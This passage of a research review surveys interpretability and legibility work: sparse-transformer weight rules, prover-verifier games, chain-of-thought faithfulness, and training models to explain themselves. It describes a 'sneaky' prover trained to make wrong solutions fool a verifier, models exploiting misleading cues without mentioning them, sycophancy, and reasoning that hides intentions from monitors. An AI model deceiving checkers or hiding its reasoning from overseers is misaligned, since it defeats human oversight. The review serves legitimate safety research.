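In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero in an otherwise unpruned network and record where in a large body of text the predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*".

They check the rule with two measures, recovery and inverse. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when they restore the weight only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when they restore it only where the rule does *not* apply. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.009, inverse is 0.1.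 A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that pass on the text used to write the rules, followed by the percentage that pass reliably across ten fresh samples.

| Network | Same text | Fresh text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
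| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two networks make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse network looks less than twice as readable as the dense one on the text used to write the rules, but more than six times as readable on fresh text, because most of the dense network's rules described chance patterns in the original sample. Sparse training therefore seems to make the network itself more readable, despite the problems with pruning.

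Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these sparse networks have no reliable rule. More of the weights might have reliable rules if the rules could refer to meaning as well as nearby words. The rates also varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the four networks ranked in the same order. A passing rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

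### Predicting the rule a network will follow

Sparse training is one way to get structure that people can read. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied the separate question of whether such structure helps people predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, using ordinary networks not trained for transparency.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules gave the right answer on every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. The string ")(" is valid by counting but invalid by nesting, and the training data had no strings of this kind. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training,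 but on the new kind some followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that distinguish points where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other points. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. This held separately among two-layer and three-layer networks, so it wasn't just an effect of the number of layers.

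To test whether the telltale head carries out the nesting rule, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose telltale head always picks out the points where closing brackets are ahead then followed the rule less well, as expected. But most networks with a telltale head had a different kind, which picks out one set of points or the other depending on how the string ends. Those that used this kind of head on the new strings followed the rule better when attention was spread evenly, so the head hindered the rule even though it was a sign that a network followed it.

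They found a milder version in 79 networks that turn statements into questions. Given "the dog that can bark will run", a network might move the first auxiliary verb ("can") or the main one ("will") to the front. Networks with an attention head that attends to the main verb tended to move the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences. Removing that head's attention hardly changed their behaviour.

A structure inside a network can predict which rule the network follows without carrying out that rule, if the same training tends to produce both. Li and colleagues suspect that the obstructive heads are a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on strings unlike the training data. A reliable sign may be enough for choosing between trained networks, but repairing a network by editing it requires knowing the cause. The researchers also found these signs in hundreds of networks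 whose behaviour on unfamiliar data they could look up, and nobody has a comparable collection for a single large model.

The ablations also show that circuit researchers who test a network only on familiar data can miss what it relies on when the data is unfamiliar. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. Some one-layer networks classified unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it fails on half of the invalid ones there.

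### The same quirk, taught in different ways

Readability also depends on incidental details of training. *The Model Organism Lottery* taught three harmless quirks (false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines) to models of about a billion weights by seven training routes, keeping the strength of each quirk about equal across routes. Using one of the study's tools, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), an investigator who didn't know the quirk identified it 41.1% of the time on average. The figure fell to 16.3% when a model had learned the quirk from a different model's outputs, and to 5.6% when that other model had learned it from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

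No route was reliably the most readable, and the ranking depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data did not reliably hide a quirk. It made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. Shuffling the training data made little difference, at least for the baking quirk, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between routes.

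A convincing comparison between a model trained for transparency and an ordinary one would repeat the result over several training routes, such as different random seeds and data orders, and with several independent readers. The same applies to models trained to keep chosen content decodable. Korznikov and colleagues matched their networks for loss and width, but trained all 35 with the same random seed and data order.

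### Behaviour under distribution shift

None of these studies of sparse transformers tests whether sparsity makes a model generalise better. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put distribution shift outside their scope. They report that Gao and colleagues' network has a loss of 2.34 on Python, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, but they give no losses for a dense network to compare. The trick with long lists comes closest to a comparison, and it also worked on dense networks of similar ability. Sparsity helped the researchers find the weakness but didn't remove it.

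In a follow-up, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested the effect of class selectivity directly by running their image networks on corrupted versions of the same datasets. Networks with more selective units were more vulnerable to the corruption than those with less selective units. However, the more selective networks held up better against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input computed to cause errors.

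## Does training a model to write checkable reasoning improve the reasoning?

Reading a network's internal structure takes special tools, but anyone can read the chain of thought, the text a language model writes on the way to an answer. This text can help a reader judge whether the answer is right. Readers often hope that it also records how the model reached the answer, which is a stronger claim. Prover-verifier games, which train models to write checkable text, are meant only to make answers easier to judge.

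### A game with a sneaky player

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a small model, the verifier, could check. The prover was instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation used in a model's initial, general training).

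In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trains against that verifier until the sneaky solutions score as highly as the correct helpful ones. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so the old errors no longer score highly and the sneaky prover has to produce subtler ones. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the data carry over.

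The game needs a sneaky role because checkability requires the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and also to reject any wrong solution that a similar model could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an outcome of an idealised game is stable if and only if it meets both conditions perfectly. The proof assumes provers that can produce any solution, so it is only a guide for real networks.

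The reward they found most effective uses V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky);
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

A helpful prover that writes a correct but slightly unconvincing solution therefore gets −1, while a wrong solution that scores 0.3 above average gets only −0.3. This reward puts being convincing ahead of being correct, but a reward with the opposite priority worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the opposite priority led the helpful and sneaky provers to adopt different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the maths, a shortcut like classifying a bird by its background. With the first reward,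 a small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but hardly better than chance in the last. With the other reward, the solutions stayed easy to tell apart.

The size of the verifier also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

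### The human study and the legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

They then asked 75 paid checkers to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgments. Each checker saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from several stages of training. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from models trained heavily for correctness as on those from less optimised models. Under training with the game, the checkers became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful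 prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written maths and was much less accurate.

These checkers played no part in the training, yet text that was easier for a small model to check was also easier for them. But all the problems came from one grade-school dataset with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether the prover's solutions stay checkable on other kinds of problem.

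The prover-verifier game achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. This gap is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model gives up so that others can check its work. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the tax may be too pessimistic, because the prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text.

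The game also produces a model that is good at writing misleading solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gets Shawna's age right but then miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three to get 15 for Shawna, then correctly multiplies 15 by five to get 75 for her father. In a pilot study, ten checkers did worse on sneaky solutions from later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

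To test whether the verifiers had improved, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against them. The new provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, none of them fooled a later-round version within 8,000 training steps. A longer or different attack might still succeed.

### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system, in which they first train a solver only for correctness and then stop changing it. A translator learns to rewrite the solver's solution so that a small verifier accepts it, and is penalised for changing the final answer. In its sneaky role, the translator sees the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it, and tries to make a wrong answer convincing.

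On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver answered 57.0% correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. A prover trained in the ordinary game answered 22.3% correctly, and the original model 9.6%. Translation preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy, so the tax disappeared on this measure.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. Their evidence that the translations are easier to check is that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round, and that sample solutions became shorter and more structured. The experiment shows that translation can keep the answer, but it had no human checkers, so it doesn't show how much easier the solutions are for a person to check.

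Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's text, and 99.8% of translations did. This is a much weaker standard than requiring the translation to state what determined the answer. Suppose a solver has learned to multiply together all the numbers in a problem. It computes the father's age as 5 × 3 × 3 = 45, which happens to be right. The translator can turn this into a perfect derivation, from Aliya's age to Shawna's to her father's, and a checker would be right to accept it. If Shawna were three years older than Aliya instead of three times as old, her father would be 30, but the solver would still answer 45. A reader could not have predicted this error from the first translation.

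A translated solution can therefore show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues accept that their own method has this limit too, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding in high-stakes settings. That is reasonable for a maths problem, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. Correctness is less helpful for predicting how the model will behave on the next problem. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) makes the related point that evidence that reasoning text reflects the computation does not establish that a monitor can use the text to catch bad behaviour, and evidence that a monitor can do so does not establish that the text reflects the computation.

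Another difficulty is that the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. When the solver is wrong, the faithful and sneaky translators in Kim and Lee's formal game both have to make a wrong answer convincing. The reader then depends entirely on the verifier having learned to reject such proofs.

One safety advantage of using a translator is that the solver's own reasoning doesn't have to please a reader. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can hide its intentions without changing them. This risk is relevant to developers' rules about using reasoning text in training.

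### Training on written reasons

Prover-verifier games reward text that a model writes for itself. A simpler approach is to give the model examples of good reasons, or rationales, along with the correct labels. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested whether this helps on tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting an author's stance. They assembled 34 Chinese datasets and had Hunyuan-turbo, a large commercial model, write 252,507 rationales, showing it the correct label before it wrote each one.

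On tasks the models had trained on, most ways of adding rationales lowered scores. A model with 7 billion weights averaged 88.5 after training on labels alone, but 84.4 when a rationale followed each label. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to averaging the loss over every word, which lets a long rationale outweigh a label of one or two words. They instead computed separate losses for the labels and the rationales and added the two. This was the only method that beat labels alone at every model size, and it raised the 7-billion-weight model's score slightly, to 88.8.

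They then used this method to test generalisation by training models on all but one task and testing them on the one left out. The models gave only a label at test time, so any gain came from what they had learned rather than from writing out reasons. The table gives average scores over four left-out tasks.

| Model size (weights) | Original model | Labels only | Labels and rationales | Gain from rationales |
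|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 8.1 |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 1.1 |

Rationales helped on every task at every size, but the gain shrank quickly as the models grew. At 7 billion weights, labels alone accounted for about 11 of the 12 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a one-point gain could easily be chance. Results on individual tasks also varied widely around the averages. The smallest model gained 14.2 points on a language-knowledge task and 0.6 on reading comprehension that needs common sense. There was also no control that paired each text with an unrelated rationale, like the random cues in visual question answering, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the content of the rationales.

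Annotators compared 50 rationales written by each model on each task, rating them for conciseness, comprehensiveness, logical coherence and faithfulness, where "faithfulness" meant that the rationale fits the text and the label. They rated the 7-billion-parameter model's rationales about as good as Hunyuan-turbo's and better than those of an original model ten times larger. In this test the model gave its label before its rationale, so the rationale can't have been a step towards the label. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the model learned to write convincing justifications, but little evidence of how it chose its answers.

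### What reinforcement learning does to reasoning text

Many current language models learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, as Kirchner and colleagues' comparison prover did, but their reasoning doesn't necessarily become as unreadable as that prover's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report some evidence of how readable their models' reasoning is, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), but they define legibility differently, which makes their results hard to compare. The paper also cites work suggesting that reasoning text may be becoming less readable.

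One way to measure readability is to test whether a weaker reader can use the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each and recorded how often the small models answered correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped the small models. Accuracy and helpfulness were weakly negatively correlated across the 12 models (−0.39), but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. The models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, so the study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

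Helpful reasoning was also easier to check, at least in mathematics. When a small model flagged solutions that it thought contained a planted error, a larger share of its flags were correct for models whose reasoning was more helpful (a rank correlation of 0.90). On graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared after the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science. Roytburg and colleagues also examined three reward models, which score text so that other models can train on the scores. Among correct solutions, the scores had almost no relation to how much the reasoning helped a weaker model.

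Faithfulness is a separate matter, and the evidence on it is mixed. *RFEval* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer take different positions. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness often declined during reinforcement learning in models that work with images and text. By contrast, the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which faithfulness improved at first but levelled off well short of reliable. When models in those experiments began to exploit a misleading cue more often, they did not become more likely to mention it.

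### Rewarding text that others can follow

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to restore faithfulness by rewarding reasoning that other models can follow. They cut off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and gave each piece to three "listener" models, each of which continued it to its own answer. The reward was the number of these nine answers that matched the original model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

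They measured faithfulness in several ways. One test adds a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is A". The score is the percentage of cases where the model's explanation mentions the hint, out of those where the hint changed its answer. Another test makes the model answer partway through its reasoning. A high score means the model needs most of the reasoning to get the answer right, so the text is less likely to be a justification written after the fact. The table gives averages over four sets of reasoning problems for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. Another language model rated readability.

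| Reward | Accuracy | Mentions the hint | Needs its reasoning | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 93.2 |
| Correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 91.1 |
| Listeners agree | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 94.7 |
| Mentions the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | not reported |
| Listeners agree, then training on correct answers | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 94.1 |

Rewarding correct answers made the reasoning a little less readable and less faithful. Rewarding agreement among listeners made it more readable and more faithful but lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Adding the two rewards worked badly because progress on correctness stalled. The method in the last row avoids this by training for agreement first and then adjusting the model with a loss computed only on the final answers. The resulting model kept more than half of the gain in how often it mentioned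 hints and was more accurate than the original.

The fourth row shows the risk of training on a measure of faithfulness. The model became much more likely to mention hints, which is one sign of faithfulness, but it depended less on its reasoning than before and was more likely to ignore mistakes that the researchers inserted into that reasoning. The listener reward did better because its effects carried over to tests it didn't directly reward.

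Still, agreement among listeners shows that the text leads *readers* to an answer, and the original model may have reached that answer another way. The benefit also depended on the training data. When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained on logic problems similar to those in one of the test sets, accuracy on that set rose from 75.3% to 83.0%, but the model mentioned hints slightly less often than before any training.

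*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or hold back, found no measurable benefit from a faithfulness reward. The reward was meant to make a model's behaviour depend on the content of its reasoning, but a model could earn it even if its behaviour depended only on whether any reasoning was present. The results also varied more across three runs with the same accuracy reward than between the accuracy and faithfulness rewards. Gains of 2 to 4 points, like those from the listener reward, therefore need to be repeated over several training runs before anyone relies on them.

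## When a model is trained to explain itself, does it describe itself or imitate?

Reasoning text comes before a model's answer and may help produce it. Researchers can also ask a model directly what its answer depends on, and train it to reply correctly. But a model trained on examples of good replies might learn only what such replies usually look like. To test whether it has learned more, researchers need to ask it questions about itself that they can answer without relying on its replies.

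### One question, with and without a hint

Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: A" and the model answers A. Researchers delete the hint and ask again, and the model answers B. They then show it the original question with the hint and ask, "If the hint were removed, would your answer change?" The correct reply is that its answer would change to B. If the model had answered B both times, the correct reply would be that its answer would stay B.

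This is a counterfactual self-explanation, a model's account of what it would do if part of its input were different. Anyone can check the account by running the model on the edited input. The check shows whether the hint made a difference, but not how it worked inside the network.

Without training, small models do badly at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They worded the hint so that removing it would change the answer about half the time, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

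A model can answer a question about itself correctly without special access to itself. Someone who knows that language models tend to follow hints on hard questions and ignore them on easy ones could often guess the same answer. Researchers therefore look for privileged self-access, which a model has if it can predict facts about itself better than another model that learned from the same data. *Looking Inward* (2024) similarly defined introspection as access to facts about oneself that the training data alone don't imply. It reported evidence of introspection in the leading models of the time, but they struggled to predict their behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and training them to introspect didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

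### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

Li and colleagues trained models to describe three kinds of fact about a target model:

- *features*, meaning which inputs activate a given direction in the target's activations;
- *activation patching*, meaning how the target's output changes when researchers replace one of its activations with the activation from a different sentence;
- *hints*, as in the example above.

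The researchers obtained the correct answers with existing interpretability tools or by running the target model, then trained an explainer to reproduce them. To test whether a model has privileged access to itself, they compared an explainer that started as a copy of the target with one that started as a different model. The table gives the percentage of replies that were correct about both whether the output would change and what it would be.

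| Kind of fact | Target | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Hints | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Hints | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

In both kinds of test, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Since both models had this advantage, it can't come simply from one being more capable.

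The patching result needs some caution. An explainer received the sentence, the position of the change and the new activation. When the researchers withheld the activation, Qwen's accuracy on itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, so it could work out most of its answers from the sentence and the position alone. It still did better than Llama did with the activation, which suggests that much of Qwen's advantage was in predicting its own outputs.

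For features, models closely related to the target have as much of an advantage as the target itself. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, a language model rated how well each explainer's descriptions matched existing labels, on a scale from 0 to 100. The copy of the target scored 76.2, Qwen3-8B 70.3, and the older Llama-3-8B, whose activations are very similar to the target's, 77.0. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a version with extra training in following instructions scored 57.1, while the target's own copy scored 43.5. Li and colleagues conclude that models with similar activations explain each other's features well. On this evidence, "privileged access" to features means being able to read the target's internal format, which a closely related model can also do.

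The feature labels were themselves unreliable. A person examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest rating and attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor labels and only about 27% to real mistakes by the explainer. In one case the label referred to technical terms about computing, while the explainer correctly described phrases of comparison such as "rather than". An explainer can therefore improve on the labels it learned from, at least occasionally. (Models trained solely to read another model's activations raise problems of their own.)

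In all these experiments, the target model stayed fixed while its copy learned to explain it. That training may change how the copy behaves, in which case a good explanation of the target would no longer describe the copy well.

### When the labels are out of date

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, turned this problem into a test. They recorded how a model behaves with and without a cue, such as a hint, and wrote the correct explanations of that behaviour. They then trained the model on those explanations with the loss

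loss = explanation error + λ × behavioural drift

The explanation error is the cross-entropy, −log p(e | q), where e is the correct explanation and q is the question about the cue. It is small when the model gives the correct explanation a high probability. The behavioural drift is the KL divergence between the original and current models' answer probabilities on ordinary questions. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The drift penalty limits how much the model changes but doesn't prevent all change.

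Those remaining changes make the test possible. Suppose training has stopped the model from following the hint on a particular question.

| | Answer with hint | Answer without hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B | It would change to B |
| Model after training | B | B | It would stay B |

All the training explanations describe the original model, so a model that has learned to imitate them should answer "it would change to B", while one that describes its present behaviour should answer "it would stay B".

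Guo and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B on unseen examples from three tasks. The first used hints. In the second, the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, and the cue was an instruction that presented the story as someone else's. A sycophantic model is kinder when the story seems to come from its user. The third was about refusals, and the cue was a description of the user's role, such as a certified sex-education teacher. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's reply matched its new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for the Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

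They call this introspective coupling. On the hint task, the explanations matched the trained model's behaviour about 88% of the time and the original model's 78.5% of the time, although the training explanations described only the original. The same pattern appeared in four other models, the largest with 32 billion weights. With λ set to zero, behaviour drifted much further, and the explanations matched the original model better than the trained one.

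The trained model's behaviour had not become easier for another model to learn, which could otherwise have explained its accuracy about itself. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain the trained model, the copy was right 78.5% of the time. That was no better than the trained model had been at explaining the original, and about ten points worse than the trained model was at explaining itself. The trained model also wasn't giving the same reply every time, since it did well both where the answer would change and where it wouldn't.

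### Does one computation produce both?

If the model uses its own behaviour to write an explanation, interfering with the behaviour should change the explanation too. Guo and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one but not the other. They copied an activation from one question to the other, at one layer and one word, and measured how much the answer changed. They did the same in the prompts that ask for an explanation and measured how much the explanation changed. Across layers and words, the two effects correlated at 0.89.

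Both prompts contain the same question and hint, so the shared text might explain some of the correlation. But the correlation was only 0.20 in the original model and 0.53 in the model trained without the drift penalty. This is good evidence that training with the penalty made the explanation depend on activations that also determine the answer.

The evidence is weaker for the other half of the explanation, where the model has to identify the answer it would give without the hint, as in "it would change to B". The researchers compared the effects of copying on that answer with its effects on the explanation. They found a correlation when copying from a "would change" question to a "would stay" question, but none in the reverse direction, and they have no explanation for the asymmetry. The comparison was also noisier because the copied words were not shared between the two prompts.

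### What makes coupling appear

Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that coupling appears when the training explanations mostly agree with the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. Coupling appeared when 70% or more were correct, but at 60% or less, accuracy collapsed for both the current and the original behaviour. Behaviour had drifted from the original model's by about the same amount at every setting, so coupling depended on the explanations agreeing with current behaviour rather than on the model staying close to the original.

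The threshold of about 0.7 did not hold in another of the study's experiments, where the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour. These agree with explanations of Qwen's behaviour on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still matched its own current behaviour better than that of either original model, although their accuracy dropped from 88% to 69%. One difference between the experiments is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The threshold experiment used a rate five times higher than usual because wrong explanations did little harm at the usual rate.

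Varying the learning rate produced evidence against the hypothesis. At high rates the model drifted far from the behaviour in the training explanations, so coupling should have weakened. Instead, the explanations became more accurate about current behaviour relative to original behaviour, while at the lowest rate they were equally accurate about both. The wider gap doesn't mean the explanations were better, because at high rates accuracy fell for both kinds of behaviour, though more slowly for current behaviour.

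Coupling also depends on how much of the network can change. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and its rank sets the size of the add-on. Coupling was absent at ranks up to 80 and appeared from 96 upwards, even though behaviour drifted less under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is only one factor and that they don't yet know how the factors combine.

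### Behaviour that the explanations never covered

Explanation training would be most useful if it let a model report changes that nobody had written explanations for. Guo and colleagues mixed nonsense questions into their explanation training, such as which label an invented classification gives to an invented crystal. The model learned only the answers to these questions. It then explained how hints affected its answers to the same questions with 90.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 79.8% on new nonsense questions, for which it had seen neither answers nor explanations. A second model, given the same explanation training but no nonsense questions, could explain the first model's behaviour only at chance, so the explanations depended on what the first model had just learned.

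They also mixed in more realistic training data, including warm, empathetic conversations that make models more sycophantic. The model's explanations of how hints affected it changed along with its behaviour. This could be an easy way to detect unintended changes during training, but so far each model has been trained to explain itself on only one task, with one form of question.

A cue also has to change the model's behaviour often enough for training to work. In the refusal data, a stated role almost never turned a helpful reply into a refusal, so the model never learned to predict that outcome. A warning system could likewise fail to predict rare behaviour, which is often what developers worry about most.

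### Self-modelling skill

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested a wider range of questions. Their nine tasks include predicting whether an edit to the prompt will change the model's answer, estimating the chance of answering correctly, picking the most important part of a prompt, and writing an edit that would change the answer. They call success at such tasks self-modelling, and they count any correct reply as a success, whatever information the model used to produce it.

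High scores can be misleading here. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore compute

skill = task score − score of the best dummy predictor

The dummy predictor uses the model's overall pattern of behaviour without using the individual question. A model that scores 0.96 where the dummy scores 0.95 has a skill of 0.01, while one that scores 0.75 where the dummy scores 0.50 has a skill of 0.25.

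DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. In one example, adding a short false statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine trials out of ten and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that it would make no difference. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that asking for variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_` would not make its code start using explicit loops. Two of its five programs used loops without that request, and all five did with it.

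These low scores contrast with *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour without being trained for it. The two results are compatible, because a model can have a small advantage over outsiders and still predict itself badly. The paper also found that performance doesn't transfer easily across models or tasks.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A second language model proposed edits to prompts from about 100 datasets. The model in training answered both versions of each prompt, and its reward depended on how well its predictions matched the actual outcomes. Training on all the tasks together raised average skill in all three models. The test questions came from four datasets kept out of training, so the models had not just memorised particular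 questions.

Training Llama on one kind of question also often improved it on others, though unevenly. In a harder test, the researchers trained models only to predict how another model would grade their conduct in long conversations. This improved GPT-OSS-20B and Llama on the ordinary tasks but made Qwen worse. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the correct replies, did not transfer reliably. Its benefits collapsed on kinds of question that weren't in training, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards didn't restore them.

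The final comparison bears on introspection. Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to change a target model's answer. If the gains came from privileged access, Llama should predict changes in its own answers better than Qwen does, but Qwen could predict them better. Models did have an advantage at predicting themselves when Qwen was compared with GPT-OSS-20B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that success depends at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it is explaining its own behaviour.

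### Where the studies conflict

Introspective coupling and privileged access are different measurements. Guo and colleagues measure coupling by comparing how well a model's explanations fit its current behaviour and its original behaviour. For privileged access, Zeng and colleagues test whether a model explains its own behaviour better than another model does. Llama would show coupling but no privileged access if its explanations fit its current behaviour 70% of the time and its original behaviour 60% of the time, while Qwen predicted Llama's current behaviour 75% of the time.

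The results on supervised fine-tuning are also compatible, because the nonsense questions changed the subject matter but kept the wording of the question about the hint, whereas Zeng and colleagues changed the kind of question. Zeng and colleagues also found no significant benefit from updating the correct answers during training, which fits Guo and colleagues' finding that fixed explanations can be enough.

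Studies disagree about whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. In Guo and colleagues' study, a fresh copy of Qwen explained the trained model less well than the trained model explained itself. Li and colleagues found that Llama explained Llama better than Qwen did, by 63.8% to 56.7%. Zeng and colleagues used the same two models and found cases where Qwen did better.

Differences in training may account for this. Guo and colleagues trained on more than 12,000 questions with a single form of hint, while Zeng and colleagues gave Llama 1,088 to 1,275 examples per task, with many kinds of edit. Zeng and colleagues also used LoRA, which produced coupling only at high ranks in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Guo and colleagues made both comparisons on Qwen, but their outside model was another copy of Qwen, so their result doesn't show how well a different model would have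 done. For now, the evidence for self-access is strongest on narrow tasks with one kind of cue, and a general improvement in self-prediction shouldn't count as introspection without a comparison to another model.

### From one style of explanation to another

A model that has learned to describe itself should be able to do so in more than one form. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this with three styles. For the text "I hate waking up early", which a model classifies as negative, they are:

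- *attribution*, in which the model names the most important word ("hate");
- *redaction*, in which it rewrites the text with that word blanked out;
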